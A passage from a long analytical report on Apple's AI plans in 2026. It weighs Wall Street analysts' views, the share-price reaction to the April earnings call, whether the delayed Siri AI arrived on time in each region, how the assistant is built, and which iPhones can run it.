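He also said nothing about charging for AI, although Mohan's question about partners had begun by asking how Apple was thinking about "broader monetization". Nearly four weeks later, Apple had still published no long-term revenue expectations for Apple Intelligence or Siri (AppleInsider, 2026). The subscriber numbers, prices and commissions were therefore the analysts' own assumptions.

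AppleInsider thought Cook's remark about AI being "essential" fitted Wedbush's view that Apple would become the "consumer hub of AI". The remark fits the argument about upgrades better than the one about services. If AI is an essential part of the phone, buyers can reasonably expect it to be included in the phone's price, and Apple would have to persuade them that extra AI features were worth a monthly fee.

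## Analysts who doubted the AI plan or saw little effect on sales

Barclays, the research firm Emarketer and the analyst Craig Moffett doubted Apple's AI plan or questioned how much investors were counting on it. Oppenheimer, Evercore, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan mostly said that other things explained the quarter's results. The two views lead to different advice, because someone who thinks iPhones sell well without a better Siri may be happy to own the shares.

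### Barclays on how AI would earn money

Barclays called the quarter's results solid and the June forecast "very strong", according to *Wall Street Splits on Apple After Q2 Beat* (Moadel, 2026). But it kept its underweight rating, which advises investors to hold less of a share than its weight in the market index. It saw a risk to forecasts for the second half of the year and wanted a clearer view of how Apple would make money from AI before becoming more positive.

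Cook's remark about Siri could not have resolved this objection, even if the date was reliable, because a 2026 release date does not show whether Apple will charge for the assistant, sell more phones because of it, or give it away to keep its customers. Cook did not address Wamsi Mohan's question about monetization. He was no more specific in January, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that building AI into the operating system "creates great value".

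In May, the optimists' answers were still their own ideas, like Wedbush's figure of $15 billion a year. Evercore suggested two ways for Apple to earn money from Apple Intelligence, including selling individual features directly, Apfelpatient reports. After WWDC, the optimists had firmer evidence. Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs pointed out that Apple would set daily limits on some features, such as image generation, and give higher limits to most subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage service. He called this a direct way to charge for AI, according to *苹果AI终于跨过第一道坎，但马拉松才刚开始* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the analysts' notes.

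Barclays can infer from this how Apple might charge, but not how much it might earn. Apple's services brought in $31 billion in the March quarter, so adding just 1% would take about $310 million a quarter. The limits would have to persuade about 52 million people to spend an extra $2 a month on storage. That is possible, since more than 2.5 billion Apple devices are in use.

*Apple’s AI Push Fails To Impress Wall Street* (Rautmare, 2026) reported that Barclays, after seeing the same presentation as Ng, said it still struggled to see how Apple would make money from AI. The complaint persisted in November, when Thoelcke (2026) wrote in *Apple Has Gotten 'Zero Out of AI.'* that Apple had just had its best fiscal year without a dollar of AI-driven revenue. This is an overstatement if it includes hardware, because AI was already adding to demand for the Mac mini, but it is a fairer description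 of what Apple earned from its own AI features.

### Emarketer on the strategy Ternus would inherit

Jacob Bourne of Emarketer was more concerned with Apple's direction than with its revenue. He thought John Ternus would need a more credible AI strategy, SiliconANGLE reported on the evening of the call. Bourne approved of the agreement with Google because it showed that Apple was willing to rely on outside AI companies. But he said investors would watch how Ternus balanced Apple's "cautious AI posture" against pressure to define the next consumer device for the AI era. He also thought expectations for the iPhone were becoming harder to meet.

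Apple's silence on the call is weak evidence that it had no strategy. Cook told Ben Reitzes that Apple does not discuss its future plans, and he would presumably have said the same whether the plan was good, bad or unfinished. Apple's record is better evidence for Bourne's view. The company had missed its deadlines for Siri, so another explanation would have meant little until people could use the product.

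David Bartosiak of Zacks Investment Research gave SiliconANGLE a more optimistic view. He called Apple's 2.5 billion active devices "the moat", meaning its protection against competitors, because each one gives Apple a chance to sell upgrades and subscriptions. This is a good reason to think Apple could be late with AI without serious harm, but it doesn't show what Apple would do with the extra time.

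### Moffett's warning about a repeat of 2024

Craig Moffett, of the research firm MoffettNathanson, was worried about the share price. He warned before WWDC that investors were again pricing in delayed AI features as a catalyst, an event that would push the shares up, as they had in 2024. With the dates and prices of the period filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. In June 2024 Apple presented the new Siri, and its shares went on to beat the market by 20 percentage points, by Morgan Stanley's count. Investors were paying for features that nobody could yet use.
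2. Apple then failed to deliver the features on time, so those investors had paid for something they did not get.
3. In May 2026 the features were still missing, but the shares were rising again. They went from $271.35 on 30 April to $310.26 on 3 June, a gain of 14%.
4. If hopes for Siri caused part of that gain, investors were paying for the same features a second time. A good launch would then add little to the price, while another disappointment could lower it.

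The third step is the weak point, because an excellent sales forecast also supported Apple's shares. Nayar reported that Morgan Stanley, by contrast, thought investors expected little from WWDC. Morgan Stanley and Moffett were both drawing on 2024, but Morgan Stanley was thinking of the rise in the shares, while Moffett was thinking of what happened to the features afterwards.

Apple's shares fell about 1% on the day of the presentation, which 许 describes as average for a WWDC day. If investors had expected very little, a working demonstration should have lifted the shares, so the fall is slight evidence against Morgan Stanley's view. But a 1% drop is too small to show that investors had expected too much.

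Moffett's comparison is also limited because the missing features did not stop people from buying iPhones in 2025 or early 2026. Investors who bought shares in 2024 because of Siri were wrong about Siri but still owned part of a growing company. His warning applies best to someone who bought just before WWDC and planned to sell soon after.

### What analysts thought had driven the quarter

According to AppleInsider, Oppenheimer said that Apple Intelligence and the Siri improvements had yet to measurably change how people upgrade, and that Apple was spending on AI before seeing any clear revenue from it.

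The firm had already raised this concern in early 2025, when its analyst Martin Yang lowered his rating on Apple. TipRanks reported that he did so partly because he saw no Apple Intelligence apps compelling enough to make people replace their phones sooner. He also expected weaker iPhone sales over the next 12 to 18 months and cut his forecast of fiscal 2026 earnings to $7.95 a share. By May 2026 the average forecast was about $8.66. Yang seems to have correctly predicted that AI would not drive upgrades but overestimated Apple's need for it to do so.

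Oppenheimer's claim is only about a measurable effect. Cook did list Apple Intelligence among the reasons people were buying the iPhone 17, but Apple publishes nothing that would separate its effect from that of the camera or the battery. The 22% growth could include a small effect from Apple Intelligence, but a large one seems unlikely because its most important feature had not come out.

Optimists such as Gene Munster could accept all of this, because their argument was about a Siri that Apple had not yet released. Oppenheimer differed from them mainly in wanting to see results first. It called the software due at WWDC and afterwards a key test of whether AI could drive growth.

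The other firms said little about Siri when explaining the quarter. Evercore credited broad growth across products and regions, led by the iPhone, which accounted for about two thirds of the $15.8 billion increase in Apple's revenue from a year earlier. Evercore also stressed China, where revenue grew 28%, or about $4.5 billion, to $20.5 billion. That was more than a quarter of Apple's growth. The promise of a new Siri is unlikely to have caused the growth in China, because even in June Apple said its new AI features were not yet coming there.

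Goldman Sachs thought the results understated demand because Apple could not get enough components. It estimated that revenue could have been 2 to 3 percentage points higher without the shortage, or roughly $2 billion to $3 billion. Kevan Parekh's remarks on the call suggest the upper half of that range is more likely. In Snell's transcript, Parekh says exchange rates added about 2.5 points to growth, and that growth would have been higher with neither the currency benefit nor the shortage. The shortage must therefore have reduced growth by more than 2.5 points.

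The shortage also limited how much Siri could have increased sales. Apple did not have enough iPhones to meet demand in the March quarter, mainly because it could not get enough of their advanced chips. If Apple had released an excellent assistant in February, many of the extra customers would have had to wait for a phone.

JPMorgan pointed to profit margins and Apple's gains in market share. It mentioned AI mainly as a cost, warning that higher spending on AI and other operations could slow earnings growth in the near term. Needham said Apple's components could become scarcer and more expensive because Amazon, Google and Meta were paying more to secure chips and memory for their AI data centres. Both firms saw AI affecting Apple's results through its expenses, and Siri's release date would make little difference to memory prices.

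The Wall Street Journal observed that Apple was not asking its investors to fund a large AI bill, which helps explain why they could be patient. A company that spends heavily on data centres needs AI revenue sooner to justify the cost than one that spends much less. AI still appeared to be costing Apple money, as its research spending was rising.

Bourne treated the same caution as a problem Ternus would have to resolve. Investors later seemed to prefer the Journal's view, at least for a while. MarketWatch's *Apple's new earnings era begins at a critical time for Big Tech* (2026) reported that Apple had become the world's largest company again at the end of October, and that its more disciplined AI spending had largely spared it from a fall in technology shares. This reflects investors' fear of large AI bills more than the quality of Apple's AI.

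### The share price on 1 May

Apple's shares rose to about $284 by midday on Friday 1 May, the day after the call. *Stock Market Update* (2026), from the market news service Briefing.com, gives a price of $281.87 at 11:05 a.m. in New York, up $10.52. The previous close was therefore $271.35, and $284 was a gain of about 4.7%. *Stock Market Today* (2026) reports a gain of 5.1% at around noon, but the shares closed only 3.3% higher, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

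The order of events on Thursday suggests that Apple's revenue forecast explains Friday's jump in the shares better than Cook's promise of the new Siri does. Apple published its results before the call, and at 1:39 p.m. Pacific time MacRumors reported the shares down about 0.5%. The call began at 2 p.m., and during it Parekh forecast that revenue would grow by 14% to 17% in the June quarter. The shares then gained 4% in evening trading, which Stocktwits' *AAPL Stock Jumps After Strong Q3 Guidance* (2026) attributed to the forecast.

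Analysts had expected growth of only about 9%. Stocktwits calculates that Apple's forecast meant quarterly revenue of $107.2 billion to $110.0 billion, the middle of which is $6 billion above analysts' average estimate of $102.6 billion. Briefing.com also thought the forecast was the main reason the shares rose. Visible Alpha (2026) instead credited record revenue, services, margins and a new $100 billion share buyback. Those probably helped, but the shares had been falling after the results came out and before the forecast, so the quarter's revenue and profit can't be the whole explanation.

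Cook's remark about Siri came shortly before the forecast on the same call, so the timing alone does not rule it out as the cause of the 4.7% rise in Apple's shares. But it is unlikely to explain the rise, because Apple had been giving 2026 as the date since the previous summer, and Google had repeated it eight days earlier. Some investors may have been relieved to hear the date again from Cook himself after the reports of trouble in February. Still, the rise added roughly $185 billion to Apple's market value, and it would be odd for a date investors already knew to add anything like that much. The daily price can't show whether the remark had a small effect of its own.

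### Three price targets compared

Brokers give reasons for their price targets, so the targets are a better guide than the day's trading to what each firm thought. Moadel compared three targets that changed after the call. The table adds the gain or loss each target implied for a buyer at $284.

| Broker | Rating | Old target | New target | Implied change from $284 | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
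| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | $315 | $330 | +16.2% | A "clean" quarter, a "remarkable" margin forecast, more confidence that Apple can offset rising costs, possible gains from its developers |
| Wells Fargo | Overweight | $300 | $310 | +9.2% | Results and forecasts "better than feared"; memory and storage costs still need watching |
| Barclays | Underweight | $248 | $253 | −10.9% | A solid quarter and strong forecast, but risk to second-half estimates and no clear plan for earning money from AI |

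All three firms raised their targets, so even Barclays thought Apple was worth slightly more after the call. But the share price rose faster than Barclays' target, so the target implied a larger fall than before. The old target was 8.6% below Thursday's closing price, and the new one was 10.9% below $284.

Only Barclays mentioned AI revenue among its main reasons. Moadel says that Barclays' negative case rests on AI monetization, but the bank also had doubts about the second half of the year, and the published figures don't show how much each concern lowered its target. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley focused mainly on costs, and Morgan Stanley made its larger argument about AI only later, as WWDC approached. The $77 gap between the highest and lowest targets therefore can't be read as a disagreement about what Siri was worth.

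Analysts who liked Apple's AI did not necessarily value its shares highly either. After WWDC, Morningstar said it liked the AI updates and that Apple's competitive position was improving, but it put the fair value of the shares at $270. That was $14 below their price on 1 May, before Apple had shown any of the new software.

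## Whether Apple kept the 2026 date

Apple released the new Siri to the public on 14 September 2026, so on the plainest reading Cook kept his promise. But Apple called the product a beta, made people join a waitlist, and offered it only in English at first. iPhone owners in the European Union did not get it, nor did anyone in China.

### From WWDC to the September release

Apple presented the assistant at WWDC on 8 June under a new name, Siri AI. It made the software available to developers that day and promised it to users "as a beta" later in the year (Apple, 2026). Cook had not said in April that it would be a beta. MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) reported that public test versions would follow in July and the general release in the fall, probably in September.

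Siri AI's new name raises the question of whether it is the product Cook had promised. MacRumors identified it as the "more personalized" Siri from WWDC 2024. Apple's announcement describes "an entirely new version of Siri" and doesn't mention 2024, but it features the same three abilities. In February, Gurman had described two separate projects, the delayed features and a larger chatbot-like overhaul for iOS 27. Siri AI combines both, so Apple seems to have given up on releasing the delayed features separately.

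The first public beta came out in mid-July. It offered Siri AI only in English and with a waitlist, according to Thurrott's *Apple Releases First Public Beta for iOS 27, macOS 27, and More*. Anyone outside the excluded regions with a suitable device could now try to get the assistant by installing the unfinished software.

Cook held his last earnings call as chief executive on 30 July. Apple discussed its plans for Siri AI on the call, but iClarified's *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans* (2026) gave more attention to shortages of iPhones, Macs and iPads, which Apple expected to get worse that quarter. The public was already testing Siri AI by then, so Apple was unlikely to miss a 2026 release altogether.

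Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple announced the release date at its iPhone event on 9 September. John Ternus had been chief executive for just over a week by then, but developers had been testing the software for three months, so the change of leader probably had little effect on the date.

Apple therefore met the deadline it had been giving since the summer of 2025. Its first announcement had implied that the features would arrive by about June 2025, so they were about fifteen months late by that measure.

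### The beta label, the waitlist and the languages

On 14 September, Apple's news page carried the headline "Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant, is here". But Siri AI "begins rolling out today in beta in English", according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026), which closely follows Apple's own description.

People who installed iOS 27 did not get the new assistant immediately. In the first test version, they had to press a "Try New Siri" button in the settings and wait for a notification, according to iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27’s New Siri AI Features Arrive?*. Some testers waited up to a week. Before the public release, MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) reported that Apple would show people an estimated wait and could adjust it based on demand and capacity. This suggests that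 Apple was worried about overloading its servers.

*Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* (Wankhede, 2026) reports that the waitlist was still slowing the rollout a week after the release. Some people therefore got access later than 14 September, but even a delay of several weeks would not have made Apple miss a deadline at the end of December.

It is unclear whether anyone was still on the waitlist in December. Apple's main news headlines up to mid-November include nothing about the waitlist ending. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple announced in November that it would introduce daily usage limits with iOS 27.3. Those limits are another way of rationing the same servers.

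Apple made faster progress with languages. According to Gizmodo, it had promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish by the end of October, with others to follow. On 26 October, five days before that deadline, it announced that Siri AI was available in more languages. German and Italian were not among the five promised for October, although Apple Intelligence already supported both.

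That day Apple also released iOS 27.2, which let Siri AI recall what it had told a user in earlier conversations. One might have expected this from the start, since the assistant had a dedicated app for revisiting conversations. Apple was evidently still filling gaps six weeks after the product's release, as one would expect of a beta.

### Why Apple withheld Siri AI from European iPhones

On the day of the WWDC presentation, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) for the absence of Siri AI from EU iPhones and iPads. The DMA is an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access on equal terms. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple objected that regulators would make it let every rival assistant directly access private data and control other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. It warned that attackers can hijack AI systems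 to steal passwords and photos or to change files and account settings.

Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", software that would sit between rival assistants and the rest of the device and give them access to the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. It said the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had rejected this and every other proposal.

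The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from introducing new products. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) also reports him saying that the 18-month plan was merely a request for an exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes his response to Apple's privacy argument, which was that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop a way of opening its system that met the EU's own privacy and security standards.

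Both accounts describe a period of 18 months in which EU iPhones would have had Siri AI before rival assistants had full access. Apple called this a gradual rollout and the Commission called it an exemption. The law does not ban Siri AI, as Regnier said, but it does attach a condition to its release, as Apple said. Neither statement settles the technical question of whether that condition is as dangerous as Apple says.

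Apple promised Siri AI to EU owners of Macs and the Vision Pro headset, which supports its claim that a legal dispute, rather than unfinished software, kept the assistant off European iPhones. However, its two announcements of 8 June contradict each other about the Apple Watch. The main announcement includes EU watch owners among those who would get Siri AI, but the statement on the Digital Markets Act excludes them because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. The statement is more likely to be correct because it gives a reason.

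Cook discussed the dispute by video with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, on 30 June. The talks were "constructive", according to the headline of Stanciuc (2026), but Siri AI remained blocked. MacRumors (2026) reported that an official compared Apple unfavourably with Google, whose changes to Android had led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how Google could comply.

Holt (2026) noted in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27* that the problem was still unresolved on release day. Apple's news page for Bulgaria, an EU member, lists no Siri AI launch from 1 to 18 November. A launch on EU iPhones before the end of December would therefore be a surprise.

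### Why China had to wait longer

Apple also said in June that Siri AI and its other new AI features would not be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. China's regulator cleared Apple Intelligence on 15 July. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026) noted that the approval was for the features Apple had announced two years earlier, and that nobody had made clear whether it also covered Siri AI.

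In August, PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* quoted a Reuters report that the features would launch "in the coming months". Apple's news list showed no such launch as of late November. According to Apple's support page, customers in mainland China will at first get only a "core set" of Apple Intelligence features, without the new ones. So even if Apple Intelligence reaches China before the end of the year, Siri AI may not come with it.

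### The three abilities promised in 2024

Apple could have met the date with a new Siri that lacked some of the features it had announced in June 2024. Comparing the examples it gave then with those it gave at the 2026 release provides a first idea of how much of the announced Siri arrived.

| Ability | Example in June 2024 | Example in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal context | Find a parent's flight details on the phone and check the landing time | Find a relative's suggestion in messages, then the recipe in an old email |
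| Awareness of the screen | Add an address from a text message to the sender's contact card | Add a team's home games from its website to the calendar |
| Actions inside apps | Send Saturday's barbecue photos to a named person | Edit and share a set of photos |

Apple delivered the first ability, at least for its own apps. Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos. It can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the search system built into Apple's devices. Apple did not repeat the flight example in its June announcement, but Siri AI can also look up current information on the web, so it has the tools for both parts of that task.

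The second ability also arrived much as Apple had described it. In both examples, Siri has to recognise information on the screen and put it in the right place in another app.

The third is less complete. In 2024 Apple promised hundreds of actions in apps from Apple and other companies. In June 2026 it promised "even more systemwide app actions" without giving a number. In September it said people could "continue" to text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible, which suggests that the old Siri could already do these things. It said they would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook or search for homework in the note-taking app Notability. So on release day Apple's own apps benefited more than most others.

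In the recipe example, Siri then adds the ingredients to a shopping list in the Reminders app, so it has to search in two places, connect what it finds, and act on it. Gurman reported in February that Siri's use of personal data and its more advanced app actions were both running late. Apple listed versions of both in September.

Companies choose examples that make their products look good, so the testers' opinions matter more. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was delighted after more than a month with the test version. He calls himself a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of search, and thinks this makes him typical of iPhone owners. Engadget's early testing also found that Siri AI could answer complex questions.

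Both reports are encouraging, but they describe test versions, and answering a question well is easier than acting correctly inside several apps. There is good evidence that the promised features exist, but much less about how often they work. Neither report includes a success rate, and Apple has not published one for Siri AI to compare with the figures that leaked in 2025.

Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) said that Apple was finally delivering what it had promised in 2024, while rivals had moved on to agents that write code and handle tasks at work. This criticism of Apple's position in AI is fair, but it doesn't affect whether Cook's date was right.

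### Three standards for judging the date

Apple clearly kept the 2026 date if any public release that year counts. The September release meets this standard, even for people who had to wait a few weeks for access, and the public test version in July arguably does too.

If Cook had promised a finished product, Apple had not delivered one by its own description. It released Siri AI as a beta and did not announce dropping that label in any of its main news headlines up to mid-November. But software companies often leave the label on products that work well, so the missing actions in other companies' apps are a better reason to call Siri AI unfinished.

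The third standard, availability to most owners of suitable devices, is harder to check because Apple does not publish device numbers by country, but sales give a rough idea. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales last year, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, and China for about 18% of revenue in the March quarter. If Apple had excluded both regions, a little over half of its sales would still have come from places where Siri AI was available. The true share must be higher, because Apple's European figure includes Britain and other countries outside the EU.

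Siri AI was available only in English in September, which reduced the number further, so it may well have reached fewer than half of the people with a suitable device. After Apple added languages in October, it probably became available to most of them. That estimate assumes that devices are spread across the world roughly as sales are, and it excludes the many older iPhones that cannot run Siri AI.

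Cook's words in April support only the first standard, since he did not say which users would get the new Siri or what condition it would be in. The analysts on the call are used to carefully worded statements and could have noticed this and asked about it.

Cook probably had good reason to leave out the regions. On 8 June Apple said EU regulators had been turning down its proposals "over the past several months", so the talks must have been under way when he spoke less than six weeks earlier. Apple very likely knew by then that the release in Europe was at risk. An investor who assumed a worldwide release was missing an important fact that Apple had not disclosed, though this doesn't make Cook's sentence false.

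Customers had reason to expect more than the bare minimum. Apple had advertised the new Siri with the iPhone 16 and, as the Australian magazine Information Age noted, had sold millions of compatible devices since making its promise. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 could reasonably have taken "this year" to mean that the advertised features would work on it, in their own country and language, by the end of December. They probably would not have minded a "beta" label if the features worked.

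Apple met that expectation for English speakers in the United States in September, two years after the iPhone 16 went on sale. Spanish speakers there had to wait until late October. iPhone owners in France still did not have Siri AI, even though it now supported French, and Apple had given no date for releasing it there.

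## Whether AI became an essential part of the devices

Cook also said on 30 April that AI was an "essential intuitive part of the experience" and not a standalone feature. This claim is harder to check than his Siri timeline because it had no deadline. "Essential" could mean that Apple has built AI deeply into its operating systems and apps, that most of the devices people own have it, or that people need it and would hesitate to buy an iPhone without it. Apple's technical documents and estimates of device numbers are enough to test the first two meanings, but testing the third requires evidence of how buyers behave.

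Siri AI came after Cook's remark and gives his claim a better chance of being true than the small features Apple had in April.

### How Cook had described AI since 2023

Cook had been saying something similar for almost three years. In August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared, Sidney Ho of Deutsche Bank told him on an earnings call that Apple said much less about AI than its peers. *Tim Cook answers critics about why Apple’s A.I. efforts seem so far* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes his reply that AI and machine learning were "integral to virtually every product that we build". One of his examples was fall detection on the Apple Watch. All six mentions of AI on the call came in that exchange, while Microsoft's call had 73 and Alphabet's had 90. Cook also said that Apple tends to announce things "as they come to market", but ten months later it announced Siri features before they were ready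 for release.

Barchart reported that by July 2025 Cook was saying of AI, "We are embedding it across our devices and platforms." He also said Apple was significantly increasing its investment.

Cook still held that AI belongs inside Apple's products and is not a product in itself. But fall detection on a watch uses AI that nobody talks to, while in 2025 "are embedding" described unfinished work with generative models. "Essential" may also be a stronger claim than "integral to virtually every product", because a technology can be in every product without mattering much to users. Cook had moved from describing what Apple builds to describing what its customers experience, which is harder for an outsider to measure.

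### How Siri AI handles a request

Apple gives the example of someone who receives a text about a potluck dinner, discusses with Siri what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Apple's engineers explained the system at a briefing after the WWDC presentation, which TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) both describe. Applied to the potluck, it works roughly like this:

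1. Speech recognition turns the spoken question into text.
2. The system orchestrator, which coordinates the whole process, builds a prompt for an AI model. It can include what is on the screen, in this case the friend's message.
3. If the question needs personal data, such as what the same friends brought last time, the orchestrator can look it up in the Spotlight index of the user's messages, emails, photos and other content.
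4. The orchestrator chooses a model according to how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. Some requests stay on the device and others go to a server.
5. If the answer needs current information from the web, Siri gets it through Apple's own World Knowledge Service, not Google Search.
6. To save the recipe, Siri uses the App Toolbox, which gives it access to actions inside apps, such as creating a note.

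Apple says the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device, but personal data may still leave it. If a server model has to answer the question about the potluck, the device presumably sends the friend's message along with the question. In its privacy notice of 14 September, Apple repeats its promise not to keep or see such data, but says it may record the approximate size of a request, which features it used and how long it took. Users can turn on a log that shows which requests their device has sent to the servers.

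The orchestrator has five models to choose from, which Apple described in a technical article in June.

| Model | Where it runs | What Apple uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General on-device work with text and images |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | More expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Most ordinary server requests |
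| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools |

Core Advanced shows how far Apple has gone to keep AI on the device. It has 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 3 billion for Core. Apple doesn't say how tightly it compresses them, but at four bits each they would take up 10 gigabytes on an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory. Apple keeps the full model in the phone's storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, or 0.5 to 2 gigabytes on the same assumption. Large server models commonly select different parameters for each fragment of text they produce. A phone's storage is too slow to load new parameters that often, so Core Advanced selects them for the whole request and updates the selection only from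 time to time.

All this supports Cook's claim in its first meaning. Another company could offer an equally good model in an app, but the app would not have the same access to the owner's messages or to actions in other apps. The EU wants Apple to share this access. People can also reach Siri AI through the iPhone's side button, the camera, the Mac's search box and almost anywhere they type. IDC (2026), a market research firm, wrote that if Apple does this well, Siri AI "stops being a feature" and becomes a new way of using all of Apple's devices.

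Apple could have released something closer to an added feature. Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri, said at the June briefing that Apple had a first version working in 2025 that built on the original Siri. The company decided that version wasn't good enough and rebuilt the assistant from scratch.

But the hardest work happens away from the device. Apple assigns "agentic tool use" to Cloud Pro, so a request that takes several steps across several apps may well depend on a server in one of Google's data centres. The server models also seem to have improved more than the basic on-device model. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. For AFM 3 Core, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. The tests compared Apple's models only with earlier ones, and the graders judged answers rather than completed tasks.

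Cook said in April that Apple's own chips powered Apple Intelligence, but its most capable model, Cloud Pro, now runs on Nvidia chips.

Apple has made AI harder to avoid on the Mac. MacRumors reports that macOS 27 no longer has a single switch for turning off Apple Intelligence. In October a free tool called RemoveMacAI became popular because it disables the features and deletes the models, which frees more than 12 gigabytes of storage. People evidently still find a Mac useful without the AI features, so AI is part of the system, but the computer can work without it.

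### Whether the Siri app contradicts Cook

Siri AI also has its own app, which looks a lot like the standalone AI that Cook said Apple was not making. People can start a conversation there or return to an old one, and iCloud copies their history to their other devices. Hindustan Times' *Inside Apple's AI architecture* (2026) reports that a year earlier Craig Federighi and Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, had said Apple saw no need for a chatbot app.

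Federighi answered that Apple sees Siri "not as a separate chatbot" but as a tool that people use while doing something else, such as editing a document. This is mostly convincing, because the app is another way to use the same system. If Apple deleted the app, people could still use Siri AI from the side button, the camera or a text field, and they would mainly lose easy access to past conversations.

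Still, Apple apparently decided that some people do want a place to go and chat. ChatGPT had accustomed millions of people to long conversations they could come back to, and an assistant that appears briefly over another app doesn't suit those well. For someone who only opens the Siri app to ask about solar eclipses, Apple's AI is in practice a standalone feature. Cook's contrast would be weaker if most people used Siri AI this way, but Apple has not published figures on how they use it.

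### Which devices can run it

iOS 27 runs on far more iPhones than Siri AI does. BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date* says the system runs on the iPhone 11 and later, while the release notes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* limit Siri AI to the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and all models from the iPhone 16 onwards. Only some of the phones that support Siri AI can run Core Advanced. The table covers the main models Apple had released by June 2026.

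| iPhone | iOS 27 | Siri AI | Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13 and 14 series; 15 and 15 Plus | Yes | No | No |
| 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max; 16 series; standard 17 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Air; 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The new system is still worth having on an old phone. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) reports that apps open up to 30% faster, a figure the company measured on a 2019 iPhone 11 Pro Max. Apple is improving these phones without its new AI, so AI cannot be essential to the iPhone their owners know.

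Morgan Stanley estimates that more than 850 million of the 1.5 billion iPhones in use cannot run Siri AI, which leaves at most 650 million, or 43%, that can. Reuters' *Apple's AI Siri will be held back by aging devices* (2026) also gives the bank's figure of more than 1.3 billion iPhones that cannot use "advanced Siri features". Cygnus links these features to about 12 gigabytes of memory, so the additional 450 million or so are apparently mostly phones that can run Siri AI but not its most demanding features.

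Owners of suitable phones also have to install the update. AppleInsider (2026) reported that 74% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years were running iOS 26 by 12 February 2026, about five months after its release. At the same rate, about 480 million of the 650 million suitable phones would have iOS 27 five months after its release. That is roughly a third of all iPhones. New phones sold since June would add to the 480 million, but Apple's regional limits would reduce the number that could use Siri AI.

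Cook's claim therefore fails for iPhones in use if "essential" means that most of them have the AI. The claim is much stronger for new iPhones, since every model from the 16 series onwards supports it. The share of iPhones in use that support the AI will also grow as people replace old phones. Based on Morgan Stanley's June figure, Apple needed about 100 million more of these phones in use to reach half. At 258 million sales a year, that would take just under five months if every new phone replaced one that doesn't support the AI. It would take longer in practice because many buyers already have a phone that does.

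Having AI on a phone also doesn't mean using it. In January, Cook said that most users of "enabled iPhones" were actively using Apple Intelligence. 9to5Mac pointed out that he did not define active use or say how many enabled iPhones there were. Someone who only reads automatic message summaries might count. Counterpoint estimated that 450 million suitable phones had shipped. A bare majority of those would be about 225 million, or 15% of all iPhones.

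Some older devices can get Siri AI with help from a newer one. MacRumors reports that Apple said in October that second- and third-generation Apple TV 4K boxes would get it if the person who manages the home has an iPhone or iPad with Apple Intelligence. An Apple TV from 2021 can therefore have Siri AI even though an iPhone 15 from 2023 cannot. The Apple Watch also needs a suitable iPhone nearby, so the age of someone's phone largely determines whether they have Apple's AI on other devices.

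### Usage limits and paid access

Even people with a compatible phone will not get unlimited use of Siri AI. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported on 9 September that Apple would set a daily limit and offer more access for a fee. Apple had mentioned daily limits in June, with image generation as its example, but in September it listed Siri AI first.

Apple has described the limits inconsistently. MacTech's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026) quotes a footnote to an Apple Watch announcement, in which Apple says Siri AI and other features "are subject to daily usage limits". On its support page, Apple instead says it will introduce limits "in the future" and that a feature will return after a "time out period", which might not be a day. If the support page is right, people who got Siri AI in September could form habits of using it before the limits began.

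Neither the footnote nor the support page gives the request limit or the price of additional requests. According to MacRumors (2026), Cook said on 30 July that there would be "some kind of upgrade possibilities" through iCloud+, and Bloomberg's Mark Gurman added that 2-terabyte storage plans had higher limits for Siri AI. Apple already ties some AI features to storage plans. Its video summaries for home security cameras work with one camera on the 2-terabyte plan, two on the 6-terabyte plan and five on the 12-terabyte plan.

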